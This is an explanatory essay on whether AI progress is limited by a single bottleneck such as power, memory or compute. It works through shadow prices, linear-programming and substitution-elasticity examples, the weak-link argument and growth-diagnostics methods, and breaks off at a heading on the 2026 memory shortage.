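# Can AI progress be traced to a single bottleneck? Binding constraints in training and inference

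## What people mean by a bottleneck in AI progress

AI progress depends on many inputs, from electricity to skilled researchers. Forecasts often single out one as the bottleneck, the input whose shortage sets the pace for the rest. Two statements from 2026 name different bottlenecks. *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026), an article from the management consultancy Roland Berger, identifies electricity as the real constraint on scaling AI. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a forum in Washington that the bottleneck used to be power but was now memory chips.

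Both claims leave out the phase of AI work they apply to. Doing research, training a model and running it for users all draw on the same hardware, but in different proportions. The claims also lack a date, which matters because a data centre needs its site and grid connection well before it needs chips, so the scarce item can change during construction. Neither claim specifies an outcome. Roland Berger and Lightcap both had the construction of data centres in mind, and whether slower construction means slower progress depends on what one counts as progress. The constraint can also differ by region. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, describes new data centres "in many regions" as waiting for power and grid approvals while hardware is available, so hardware may still be late in other regions.

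People use "bottleneck" for almost any input that is scarce or expensive, which causes some of the confusion. A binding constraint is, more narrowly, a limit whose relaxation would raise the outcome being measured, with everything else held fixed. (Economists call the gain from one extra unit the shadow price.) Stated in full, Lightcap's claim might be that in 2026 more memory chips would have let OpenAI add data-centre capacity faster, while more electricity alone would not. If some of an input is unused, the constraint on it has slack and does not bind, so adding more of that input changes nothing.

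A market shortage of an input does not by itself show that the input is the bottleneck in AI progress. *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026) reports that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large companies have warned that a memory shortage will constrain their production. That shortage may limit the output of cars and phones, but an AI developer that outbids carmakers for the same chips still gets them, at a higher price, and may have a different binding constraint.

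### The chain of inputs

Computing power, or compute, depends on a chain of inputs that starts with electricity. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts and will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, enough for millions of American homes. Some developers are now looking for their own supplies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly agreed to commit $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The report originated with the Financial Times, and Reuters could not verify it.

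A data centre turns a power supply into usable computing capacity by housing the machines, distributing current to them and removing their heat. Roland Berger treats the grid connection as one limit and the difficulty of powering and cooling densely packed racks as another. Politics can also hold up construction. INFORMS reports that opposition from local communities and officials blocked $18 billion of data-centre projects in one year.

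Logic chips do the arithmetic for training and inference. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them a chip performs per second. Nvidia's H800 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s, but chips run well below their peak in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the main stage of training achieves 15 to 35 percent of it. Most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan. Anthropic lists dependence on Taiwan among the risks in its share prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

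Memory chips store the numbers that make up a model and feed them to the logic chips. The ordinary kind, found in almost every electronic device, is DRAM (dynamic random access memory). AI chips use a stacked version called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic chip and delivers data much faster. Networks join thousands of chips so that they can work on one model together, and can also link separate sites. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data-centre campuses. Spreading out a training run in this way makes it less dependent on any one power connection.

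Training a model requires data and methods as well as hardware. The data includes text, images, recordings and, increasingly, material that other models generate. Researchers devise the methods and choose which to try. Developers pay for all of this and commit the money far in advance. Observer puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion in November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with only $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

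Such early commitments reflect lead time, the delay between ordering more of an input and being able to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents short-term compute at a higher unit cost when demand exceeds that capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took on $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic could pay to shorten the wait only because others had machines to rent out.

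Some disagreements about the bottleneck disappear when the inputs are treated as a chain, in which one input helps produce the next. Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that compute limits progress more than data does, because existing text and other media will last for at least a few more years and developers can use compute to generate training data. Similarly, a forecaster who names compute and one who names power may be describing the same shortage, since compute requires power. It is harder to reconcile a forecast that names power with one that names memory, because compute requires both and a surplus of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution.

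Slack also depends on whose limit is meant. When *AI in 2030* was published, a single frontier training run, meaning one for a model among the most capable of its day, used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips. The world's stock of chips therefore did not limit the size of the largest run. The limit was more probably what a given developer could buy or rent, since the other 97.5 percent may have been in use for other work. Epoch AI expected the compute used in frontier training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year and the installed stock to grow 2.3-fold a year. At those rates, one run would need the entire stock in roughly five to seven years.

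### Three uses of computing power

Developers spend compute on experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, they test ideas, often at a small scale, to learn which methods work before committing to an expensive run. A final training run applies the chosen methods at full scale and produces the model that the developer releases. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer, a page of code or an image.

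The categories partly overlap. When a researcher asks a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, to set up an experiment, the agent's work is inference done for research. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubles roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026.

The most recent figures on how compute is divided come from Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took no more than another 7 percent, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The split had shifted considerably since the first half of 2025, when serving paying customers took as much as 44 percent. For all of 2025, Epoch AI calculated from press reports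 that inference took about 40 percent ($2.7 billion, against $4.1 billion for research and training).

Anthropic does not disclose how much of its research and development compute goes to final training runs, but Denain and Wu estimate the share for three other companies. They calculate that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their costs when they listed on the stock exchange. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data and unreleased models. If Anthropic's ratio is in the same range, final runs accounted for 6 to 15 percent of its total compute spending in early 2026, and experiments and internal use for more than half.

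That calculation is crude. The estimates for the Chinese companies have wide error bars, and MiniMax's figure drops to about 12 percent without one family of models. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of arithmetic. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on them probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

A different estimate from Epoch AI divides AI's electricity demand roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. That gives training a far larger share than any of the company accounts do. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since "training" can include more than the final runs of released models. Part may also come from coverage, since OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably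 used less than half, by Epoch AI's estimate. The accounts are firmer evidence of how a leading developer uses its chips, but they provide little information about how everyone else's are used.

### Three outcomes under one name

"AI progress" may refer to what the strongest existing model can do. Researchers track this with scores on standard tests or with the length of the tasks a model can complete. Forecasters usually mean this kind of progress when they ask when AI will be able to do a given job.

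Progress may also mean the amount of AI work that developers can serve, usually measured in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads or writes. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A business that wants AI to do much of its paperwork may care more about this capacity than about the best score on a test.

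A third meaning is the rate at which algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the requirement halves. One simple measure is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about two and a half each year.

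Algorithmic progress, AI capability and economic output affect one another, but they do not share all their inputs. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithmic improvements depend on researchers, experiment compute and AI systems that help with the research, which need inference compute. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data. A shortage of experiment compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress first and capability only as a result, whereas a shortage of training data would limit capability directly. Capability is in turn one of the inputs to economic output.

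Suppose customers ask for 100 million tokens an hour from a newly released model, and the developer's inference chips can produce 80 million. Compute is a binding constraint on the number of tokens served, since ten percent more chips would raise output to 88 million. The extra chips would not raise the model's score on a test, because serving more customers does not change what the finished model can do. They also would not speed up the search for better algorithms, as long as the researchers have their own chips and keep them.

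Anthropic wrote in its 2026 share filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Yet Tom's Hardware estimated that the company used at least 66 percent of its compute for training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool for all workloads, so it can move chips from research to serving customers. If it did, a shortage that began in serving would slow research as well.

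## When one constraint binds and when several do

The claim that a single input limits AI progress is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. There is one outcome to measure.
2. Production takes inputs in fixed proportions, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another.
3. The supply of every input is fixed over the period in question.
4. Inputs cannot move from one use to another.

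If all four premises hold, one input normally limits output, and adding more of any other input has no effect. This conclusion follows from the premises, so people who disagree about the bottleneck often disagree about a premise, even when they are arguing about power and memory chips.

### Fixed proportions

Suppose a unit of output requires a₁ units of one input, a₂ of another and so on, and the supplies are x₁, x₂ and so on. With fixed proportions, output is

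Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who described whole economies in terms of fixed input requirements. A similar idea appeared earlier in agriculture. In the nineteenth century, the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised the law of the minimum, which holds that the nutrient in shortest supply, relative to what the plant needs, sets the yield of a crop. If a field lacks phosphorus, for example, adding nitrogen will not raise its yield.

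Suppose a unit of AI training takes 1 unit of power, 1 of memory and 3 of arithmetic, and a developer has 10 units of power, 18 of memory and 24 of arithmetic. The power is enough for 10 units of training, the memory for 18 and the arithmetic for 8, so the developer can do 8 units of training. Arithmetic binds even though it is the largest of the three supplies, because each unit of training uses three times as much arithmetic as power or memory.

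One more unit of arithmetic would allow another third of a unit of training, so the shadow price of arithmetic is one third. Power and memory have a shadow price of zero because 2 units of power and 10 of memory are unused. This follows from a general rule called complementary slackness, which says that each input's unused amount multiplied by its shadow price equals zero. An input can therefore have a positive shadow price only if all of it is used.

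However, a developer can run out of an input and still gain nothing from more of that input alone. With supplies of 8, 8 and 24, all three inputs run out at 8 units of training. More power, memory or arithmetic alone would not increase training, although losing a unit of any of them would reduce it. By the strict definition, none of the three is a binding constraint.

Such exact ties require supplies to be in the same ratio as the requirements, so one input normally binds. Near ties are more plausible, because planners try to balance inputs to avoid paying for chips they can't power. With supplies of 8.2, 8.4 and 24, arithmetic would still be the bottleneck, but adding more of it would raise training by only about 2.5 percent before power ran out. A forecaster can therefore identify the right bottleneck and still badly overestimate what removing it would achieve.

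### Two activities that share inputs

Suppose that a unit of inference takes as much power as a unit of training, three times the memory and a third of the arithmetic. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| | Power | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supply | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Needed for one unit of training | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Needed for one unit of inference | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A developer that only trains stops at 8 units, as before, because arithmetic runs out. One that only runs models stops at 6, because memory runs out. The first leaves 2 units of power unused and the second leaves 4. An analyst who studied each activity separately would conclude that arithmetic is the bottleneck in training, memory is the bottleneck in inference, and there is spare power in both.

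Now let the developer do both and move inputs freely between them. To compare mixes, it needs a common measure of value. Say that a unit of training is worth 4 and a unit of inference is worth 6. With T units of training and I units of inference, the developer maximises 4T + 6I subject to three limits:

- Power: T + I ≤ 10
- Memory: T + 3I ≤ 18
- Arithmetic: 3T + I ≤ 24

This is a linear programme, so at least one best solution lies at a corner of the region that the limits allow. Apart from doing nothing, there are four corners: 8 units of training and no inference, worth 32; 6 units of inference and no training, worth 36; 7 of training and 3 of inference, worth 46; and 6 of training and 4 of inference, worth 48. The last is the best mix. It uses all 10 units of power and all 18 of memory, and leaves 2 units of arithmetic unused.

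Power and memory bind. Arithmetic has slack, so its shadow price is zero. At the best mix, the inputs used in one unit of each activity must be worth exactly as much as the unit. If p is the shadow price of power and m that of memory, training gives p + m = 4 and inference gives p + 3m = 6, so p = 3 and m = 1. At these prices, the developer's whole supply of power and memory is worth 3 × 10 + 1 × 18 = 48, which equals the value of the output.

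Power had slack when training and inference were considered separately, but it has the highest shadow price when the developer combines them. Training leaves memory idle and inference leaves arithmetic idle, so combining them makes better use of both resources and allows 10 units of activity in total, more than either activity could reach alone. Each unit needs power. Studying one activity at a time would not have revealed this limit, because power restricts only their sum.

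A shadow price holds only over a certain range. Each extra unit of power is worth 3 until the supply reaches 10.5, when arithmetic also runs out and more power adds nothing. Unlimited power would therefore raise the value of the developer's output only from 48 to 49.5, or about 3 percent. The shadow price of memory is only 1, but it holds over a wider range, until memory reaches 30 units and the developer has stopped training altogether.

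The choice of outcome also matters. If the supply of memory rises from 18 to 19, the best mix shifts to 5.5 units of training and 4.5 of inference. Total value rises by 1, but training falls by half a unit. Someone who measured progress by the amount of training would conclude that more memory slowed it, while someone who counted tokens served would conclude that more memory helped. Assuming a single outcome therefore involves an implicit decision about how much each activity counts.

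That decision can change which constraints bind even if supply stays the same. If inference is worth 3 instead of 6, for example because customers will pay less for it, the best mix becomes 7 units of training and 3 of inference. Memory now has 2 units of slack, while arithmetic and power both bind, with shadow prices of 0.5 for arithmetic and 2.5 for power. The full pattern, with the value of training held at 4, is as follows.

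| Value of a unit of inference | Training | Inference | What binds |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Below 1.33 | 8 | 0 | Arithmetic |
| 1.33 to 4 | 7 | 3 | Power and arithmetic |
| 4 to 12 | 6 | 4 | Power and memory |
| Above 12 | 0 | 6 | Memory |

A surge in demand for a new product could move a developer down this table within weeks, even if its machines and buildings stayed the same. If the news then reported a memory shortage, the cause would be the surge in demand rather than a fall in the supply of memory.

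In the table, the number of binding constraints equals the number of activities the developer carries out, as is usual in a linear programme. A developer that also ran experiments, which have their own mix of requirements, could easily face three binding constraints at once.

The result depends on every unit of an activity being worth the same, which is not very realistic. Suppose instead that each additional unit of inference is worth less than the one before, and that its value drops to 4 at 3.5 units. The best mix is then 6.5 units of training and 3.5 of inference, which leaves one unit of memory and one of arithmetic unused. The only binding constraint is power, the one input that seemed plentiful in both training and inference.

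All of this assumes that inputs can move between uses. If they can't, each activity again has a single bottleneck. Suppose the developer had instead split everything in half, giving each activity its own 5 units of power, 9 of memory and 12 of arithmetic. Training would stop at 4 units for lack of arithmetic, and inference at 3 for lack of memory. At values of 4 per unit of training and 6 per unit of inference, output would be worth 34 instead of 48, and 3 units of power would sit idle.

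Developers move compute between uses, sometimes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably small, so the figure is little help in estimating how much compute moved. But such rapid growth means that a developer's division of compute in one half-year is a poor guide to its division in the next.

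### When inputs can partly replace each other

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Researchers with few chips can design experiments more carefully, and researchers with many can try more ideas and see what works. The standard way to describe such partial replacement is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two inputs A and B with equal weights, it is

Y = [½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

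As the elasticity σ approaches 0, the formula approaches Leontief's minimum. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is the square root of A × B, known as the Cobb–Douglas function. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the same function to AI research, with compute and researchers' labour as inputs. Of their two estimates of σ, one is below 1 and the other is above 1.

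The next table starts with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1. A stays at 1 and B increases.

| σ | Output at B = 2 | Output at B = 10 | Output at B = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 31.6 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 266 | None |

With σ = 0, A is a bottleneck in the full sense, and a tenfold increase in B adds no output. With σ = 0.5, the same increase raises output by 82 percent, but increasing B alone can never more than double output. When σ is 1 or higher, increasing B can raise output without limit.

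The row for σ = 0.5 has a simple interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Suppose each process uses 50 units of compute, and AI-assisted research cuts one of them to 5. The total falls from 100 to 55, so the algorithm is 1.82 times as efficient. If the improved process needed no compute at all, the total would still be 50 and the gain only twofold. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect this limit to produce "growth spurts" in AI, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts of the work it is good at, then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the rest.

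Between the extremes, being a bottleneck is a matter of degree. If A is 1, B is 10 and σ = 0.5, one percent more of A raises output by 0.91 percent, and one percent more of B raises it by 0.09 percent. A can reasonably be called the bottleneck, although both constraints bind by the strict definition, since more of either input raises output. With σ = 1, one percent more of either input raises output by 0.5 percent. With σ = 2, one percent more of A raises output by only 0.24 percent, compared with 0.76 percent for B, so the same percentage increase helps more when it goes to the input that is already plentiful.

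Even when σ is below 1, the ceiling may be too distant to matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives ceilings for the case where both inputs have equal weight. Output can rise at most 4-fold when σ is 0.67, 32-fold when it is 0.83 and 1,024-fold when it is 0.91. A forecaster who knows only that two inputs are complements therefore can't tell whether output growth from increasing one of them will stall almost immediately or after several more years of rapid expansion.

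σ is hardest to measure when inputs change little, because it then has little effect on output, and nobody has data on the large changes where it matters most. When B doubles, outputs at σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 differ by less than 10 percent. When B rises a thousandfold, they differ by a factor of about 130. Forethought points out that estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Such estimates may be adequate for next year's plans, but they cannot support a claim about what happens when one input grows by several orders of magnitude.

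### When a developer can buy everything

In the earlier example, the developer had a fixed supply of each input. If it can instead buy as much of each as it likes at a fixed price, its budget is the only constraint. Suppose power, memory and arithmetic each cost $1 a unit and the developer has $52, the cost of its original supplies. A unit of training and a unit of inference both cost $5, but inference is worth more, so the developer spends everything on inference. It produces 10.4 units and raises the value of its output from 48 to 62.4. This takes 31.2 units of memory, far more than the 18 that used to limit it.

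(In practice the developer would not abandon training. The value of further inference would decline as supply grew, and the developer would divide its money so that the last dollar brought the same gain in both activities.)

The same logic applies to the choice among inputs. Suppose A costs $4 a unit and B costs $1, with σ = 0.5 and a budget of $60. A developer that buys 5 units of A and 40 of B gets an output of 8.9. Another dollar spent on A would add about 0.40 to output, while another dollar spent on B would add only 0.02. A is the bottleneck, and the developer can raise output by buying more A and less B. As it shifts spending, the gain from another dollar of A falls and the gain from another dollar of B rises. The two gains are equal at 10 units of A and 20 of B, where output is 13.3 and another dollar spent on either input adds 0.22.

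Cunningham and colleagues state the general condition that a firm minimising costs buys each input up to the point where its price equals a common multiplier times its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. The extra output per dollar is then the same for every input; otherwise, the firm could produce more on the same budget by shifting money to the input with the larger gain. No input is then the bottleneck in any useful sense, and the only constraint is the budget. This is also true when inputs must be used in fixed proportions, because the developer buys them in the required ratio and uses them all up together.

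A constraint of this kind is easy to miss. A small gift of compute would help such a developer only about as much as the equivalent in cash, but the developer might well say that compute is holding it back, because it would like more and compute is its largest expense.

The condition fails when a developer cannot buy more of an input in time at any price, either because a supplier rations its customers or because a grid connection takes years. It also fails when a buyer is so large that its own orders drive up the price. At any given moment, most developers can buy more of some inputs but not others, and which ones they can buy depends on how far ahead they plan.

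A single company and the industry can also face different constraints. If the world can produce only a limited number of memory chips this year, memory may be a binding constraint on the industry's total output. The price of chips then rises until developers together want no more than exist, so each developer can find chips for sale but is limited by its budget. Memory may therefore be the bottleneck for the industry while money is the bottleneck for a company within it.

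In Whitfill and Wu's model, a firm changes the ratio of its inputs in response to their relative prices, and σ measures the size of that response. If one input halves in price relative to another and σ is 0.5, the firm uses about 1.41 times as much of it relative to the other. This increase doesn't fully offset the lower price, so relative spending on the cheaper input falls to about 71 percent of its earlier level. If σ is 2, relative use quadruples and relative spending doubles. An input that becomes cheaper therefore takes a smaller share of costs when it is a complement and a larger share when it is a substitute.

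### The weak-link argument

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has argued that bottlenecks will persist even if AI becomes extraordinarily capable. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like that decision weak links, because output depends most on the tasks that have improved least.

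According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI capabilities will continue to grow very rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. His argument is about economic output, not the capability of the best model, but the same reasoning applies to AI research if research consists of tasks that cannot replace one another.

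Jones and Tonetti (2026) formalize the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I* by modeling the economy as a large set of tasks. Within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, with a baseline value of 0.3. A machine may therefore completely replace a worker in one task without helping with the next, so easy replacement within tasks does not remove the bottleneck.

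To find out what happens when machines become infinitely good at some of the tasks, they derive a formula. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy today, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2 percent. Even if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of the economy and roughly half of all paid work, output would rise by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3. The result is very sensitive to σ. The same change would raise output by half at σ = 0.5 and more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

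The best evidence that σ is low comes from computers' share of US business income, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power has grown enormously. When an input becomes abundant, its share of spending falls if it is a complement to other inputs. Most of the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite for the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by handing more tasks to machines.

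Jones and Tonetti's historical calculation supports the same conclusion but rests on weaker data. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, US businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity (output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain) between then and 2023. In other words, better machines for the tasks already automated would soon have stopped helping. But they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure how many tasks firms had automated, a step they themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

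With a low σ, forecast growth can still be slow or fast, depending on how quickly machines improve and take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti show this in two simulations that both use σ = 0.3. In one, they assume that AI continues the pattern of past automation, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, they assume that the whole economy advances like the computer industry, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

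Coey (2026) gives the main reply in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objecting that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a single common stock of ideas improves productivity across all tasks. In reality, a bottleneck attracts effort because relieving it can be very profitable. AI developers already respond to scarcity this way when they use compute to generate training data. If innovation flows to the weakest links, they should strengthen faster than in the model. Coey concedes that such extensions to the model are much easier to suggest than to build, and does not estimate the size of the effect.

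Forethought makes a related point. A production method is limited by its tightest bottleneck, but there may be several methods, and a developer needs only one that works. If progress through large experiments stalls for lack of compute, researchers can try to learn more from small ones. Progress depends on the best available method, so a bottleneck in one method limits overall progress only if the others have bottlenecks too. The argument does not show whether AI research has enough alternatives, which is an empirical question.

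Forethought also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms learn to organise production around whatever has become plentiful. Some of the theory behind this comes from Charles Jones's *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, which derives the production function from the distribution of ideas for combining inputs. If that distribution is Pareto, with a few ideas far better than the rest, the economy as a whole has σ = 1 and the ceiling disappears.

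Substitution can also become harder as one input grows. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* responds to Matthew Barnett's estimates of the effects of automating remote work. In his optimistic case, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 10, a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce raises output about 300-fold. The reply describes an economy of accountants, whose work is mostly remote, and bricklayers, whose work mostly is not, though both trades need some of each kind. As remote work becomes cheap, both spend a growing share of their budgets on work that cannot be done remotely, and σ for the whole economy falls. In one version, σ starts slightly above 10, but output levels off at about 2.3 times its initial value.

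The example is stylised, but it casts serious doubt on treating easy substitution today as proof that there will be no bottleneck later. A bottleneck today may not be permanent either, because firms may find new ways to use what they have in abundance. Jones's result describes where that process leads if ideas follow a Pareto law, but not how long it takes.

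## How to find out which constraint binds

The worked examples gave the supply of every input and the amount each activity needed, so arithmetic was enough to find the binding constraint. Outsiders do not have such figures for an AI developer, and even the developer can only estimate what it would do with more power or memory. Economists who advise poor countries similarly want to know whether capital, skills, electricity or honest government would do most for growth, but they cannot observe shadow prices directly. Their best-known method for working from indirect evidence is growth diagnostics.

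### Growth diagnostics

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco devised the method in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), after many governments had adopted similar market reforms with very different results. A government has limited political capital, so the economists wanted it to begin with the reform that would help most.

Their method starts from low growth, and the analyst first asks whether investors face a high cost of finance or a low return. If the return is low, an investment may be unproductive because workers lack skills or the roads are bad, or it may be productive but leave the investor with little after taxes and corruption. The analyst works down this decision tree and discards explanations that do not fit the evidence.

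In the 1990s, Brazil and El Salvador both saved and invested little, and their workers had among the fewest years of schooling in Latin America. But prices suggested that savings and education were scarce relative to demand only in Brazil. Brazil had borrowed heavily abroad and paid a real overnight interest rate of over 30 percent in 1998, and its returns to schooling were about the highest in the region. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, its banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow, and its returns to schooling were below the regional average. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings held back Brazil, while El Salvador lacked profitable investments.

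El Salvador also provided something close to an experiment. Emigrants began to send home far more money, which could have paid for more investment, but domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment barely changed. If savings had been the bottleneck, investment should have risen.

An obstacle can be very large without being the most binding. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. Removing it would achieve little, because there is hardly any industry to benefit. He describes the result of removing one obstacle while leaving the others in place as

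total effect = direct effect + sum of indirect effects

Negative indirect effects can offset a reform's positive direct effect. If tariffs have made a country's car industry too large, for example, cheaper imported steel will make it even larger. These effects are hard to predict, so Hausmann and colleagues recommend choosing the reform with the largest direct effect, which indirect effects are least likely to cancel.

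Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, later explained how to gather and weigh the evidence. As Lippolis (2022) summarises their approach in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, a constraint probably binds if it passes four tests:

1. Its shadow price is high.
2. The outcome changes significantly when the constraint tightens or loosens.
3. People and firms are trying to get round it.
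4. Those who need little of the scarce input do better than those who need a lot.

Hausmann illustrates the fourth test with animals in the Sahara, in an essay quoted in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Camels, which need little water, are common there, while hippopotamuses, which need a lot, are scarce. An observer could infer that water is the binding constraint without measuring rainfall.

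Electricity shows how the tests work in practice. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) reviewed 55 growth diagnostics covering 48 countries. Official electricity prices were a poor guide, since several African governments set them below the cost of supply even where power was short. The amount firms pay to avoid the shortage is more informative. In Uganda, running a private generator costs two to six times as much as power from the grid, and large firms in Nepal generate 40 percent of their electricity themselves, at three to four times the grid price. These figures are evidence of a binding constraint under both the first test and the third.

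Evidence for the second test was weaker. One study estimated that limited and unreliable electricity cost Ghana at least 5.6 percent of GDP, but this was an estimated loss, not an observed rise in output after supply improved. Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7 percent a year when only 24 percent of its people had electricity. Growth also raises demand for power, so a shortage may result from growth as well as slow it.

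The tests rely on Bayesian reasoning, in which an analyst starts with a prior probability that a constraint binds and revises it after observing each symptom. A symptom is strong evidence only if it is rare where the constraint does not bind. Suppose the prior is 30 percent. If high prices occur in 90 percent of cases where an input binds but also in 60 percent of cases where it does not, observing them raises the probability only to 39 percent. A symptom that occurs in 70 percent of cases where the input binds and 10 percent of cases where it does not would raise the probability from 30 to 75 percent.

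Dixit (2007), in *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, favoured a Bayesian approach, which would require researchers to estimate such probabilities from past cases. Lippolis reports that Hausmann and colleagues conceded this would be better in theory than a decision tree, but kept the tree because it is easier to follow. AI has had too few bottlenecks for researchers to estimate the probabilities with any confidence.

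### Criticisms and replies

The method often fails to produce a single answer. Mercer-Blackman writes in *Constraints to growth* that it seldom yields priorities, because almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. The electricity review supports her, since many analysts listed several binding constraints at once. They named risks such as corruption, insecure property rights and taxation as binding in 78 percent of the studies, and poor infrastructure in 56 percent.

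Rodriguez, whom Lippolis cites, asked in 2005 why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. The inventors of the method have often recommended tackling several constraints together. Rodrik replies, correctly, that having many constraints is no argument against setting priorities, but this does not show that the four tests can rank them. When two inputs bind together, as power and memory did in the earlier example, both should pass all four tests.

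Other critics doubt that two analysts would reach the same diagnosis. Habermann and Padrutt (2011) argued that the method is so flexible that the result depends heavily on how the analyst applies it. Felipe and Usui (2008) pointed out that the signals are hard to identify and that the branches of the tree are not independent. Rodrik accepts that the signals depend on a model of the economy, but sees having to state the model as an advantage. If someone recommends a reform, others can ask which constraint it would relax and what evidence there is that the constraint binds. The same questions are useful in AI. Anyone who recommends approving power plants faster to speed up AI presumably thinks that power binds, and should be able to point to chips waiting for a power connection.

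Aghion and Durlauf noted in 2009 that the method fails when an input lacks both supply and demand. A country might have few engineers and no firms that would employ them. Engineers' wages would then be low, so by the price test, the country would appear to have enough. A similar problem could arise with a new type of memory if manufacturers don't make it because no chip uses it, and chip designers don't use it because nobody makes it.

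Felipe and Usui also objected to treating investment as the key to growth, since many periods of rapid growth did not begin with a rise in investment. In the short run, a country may gain more by using its existing capital better than by investing more. The tests identify only what binds now, whereas many AI forecasts concern what will bind in five years.

Rodrik concedes that analysts can never be sure they have found the right constraint. The tests still help rule out poor explanations and show where evidence is missing.

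### The memory shortage of 2026

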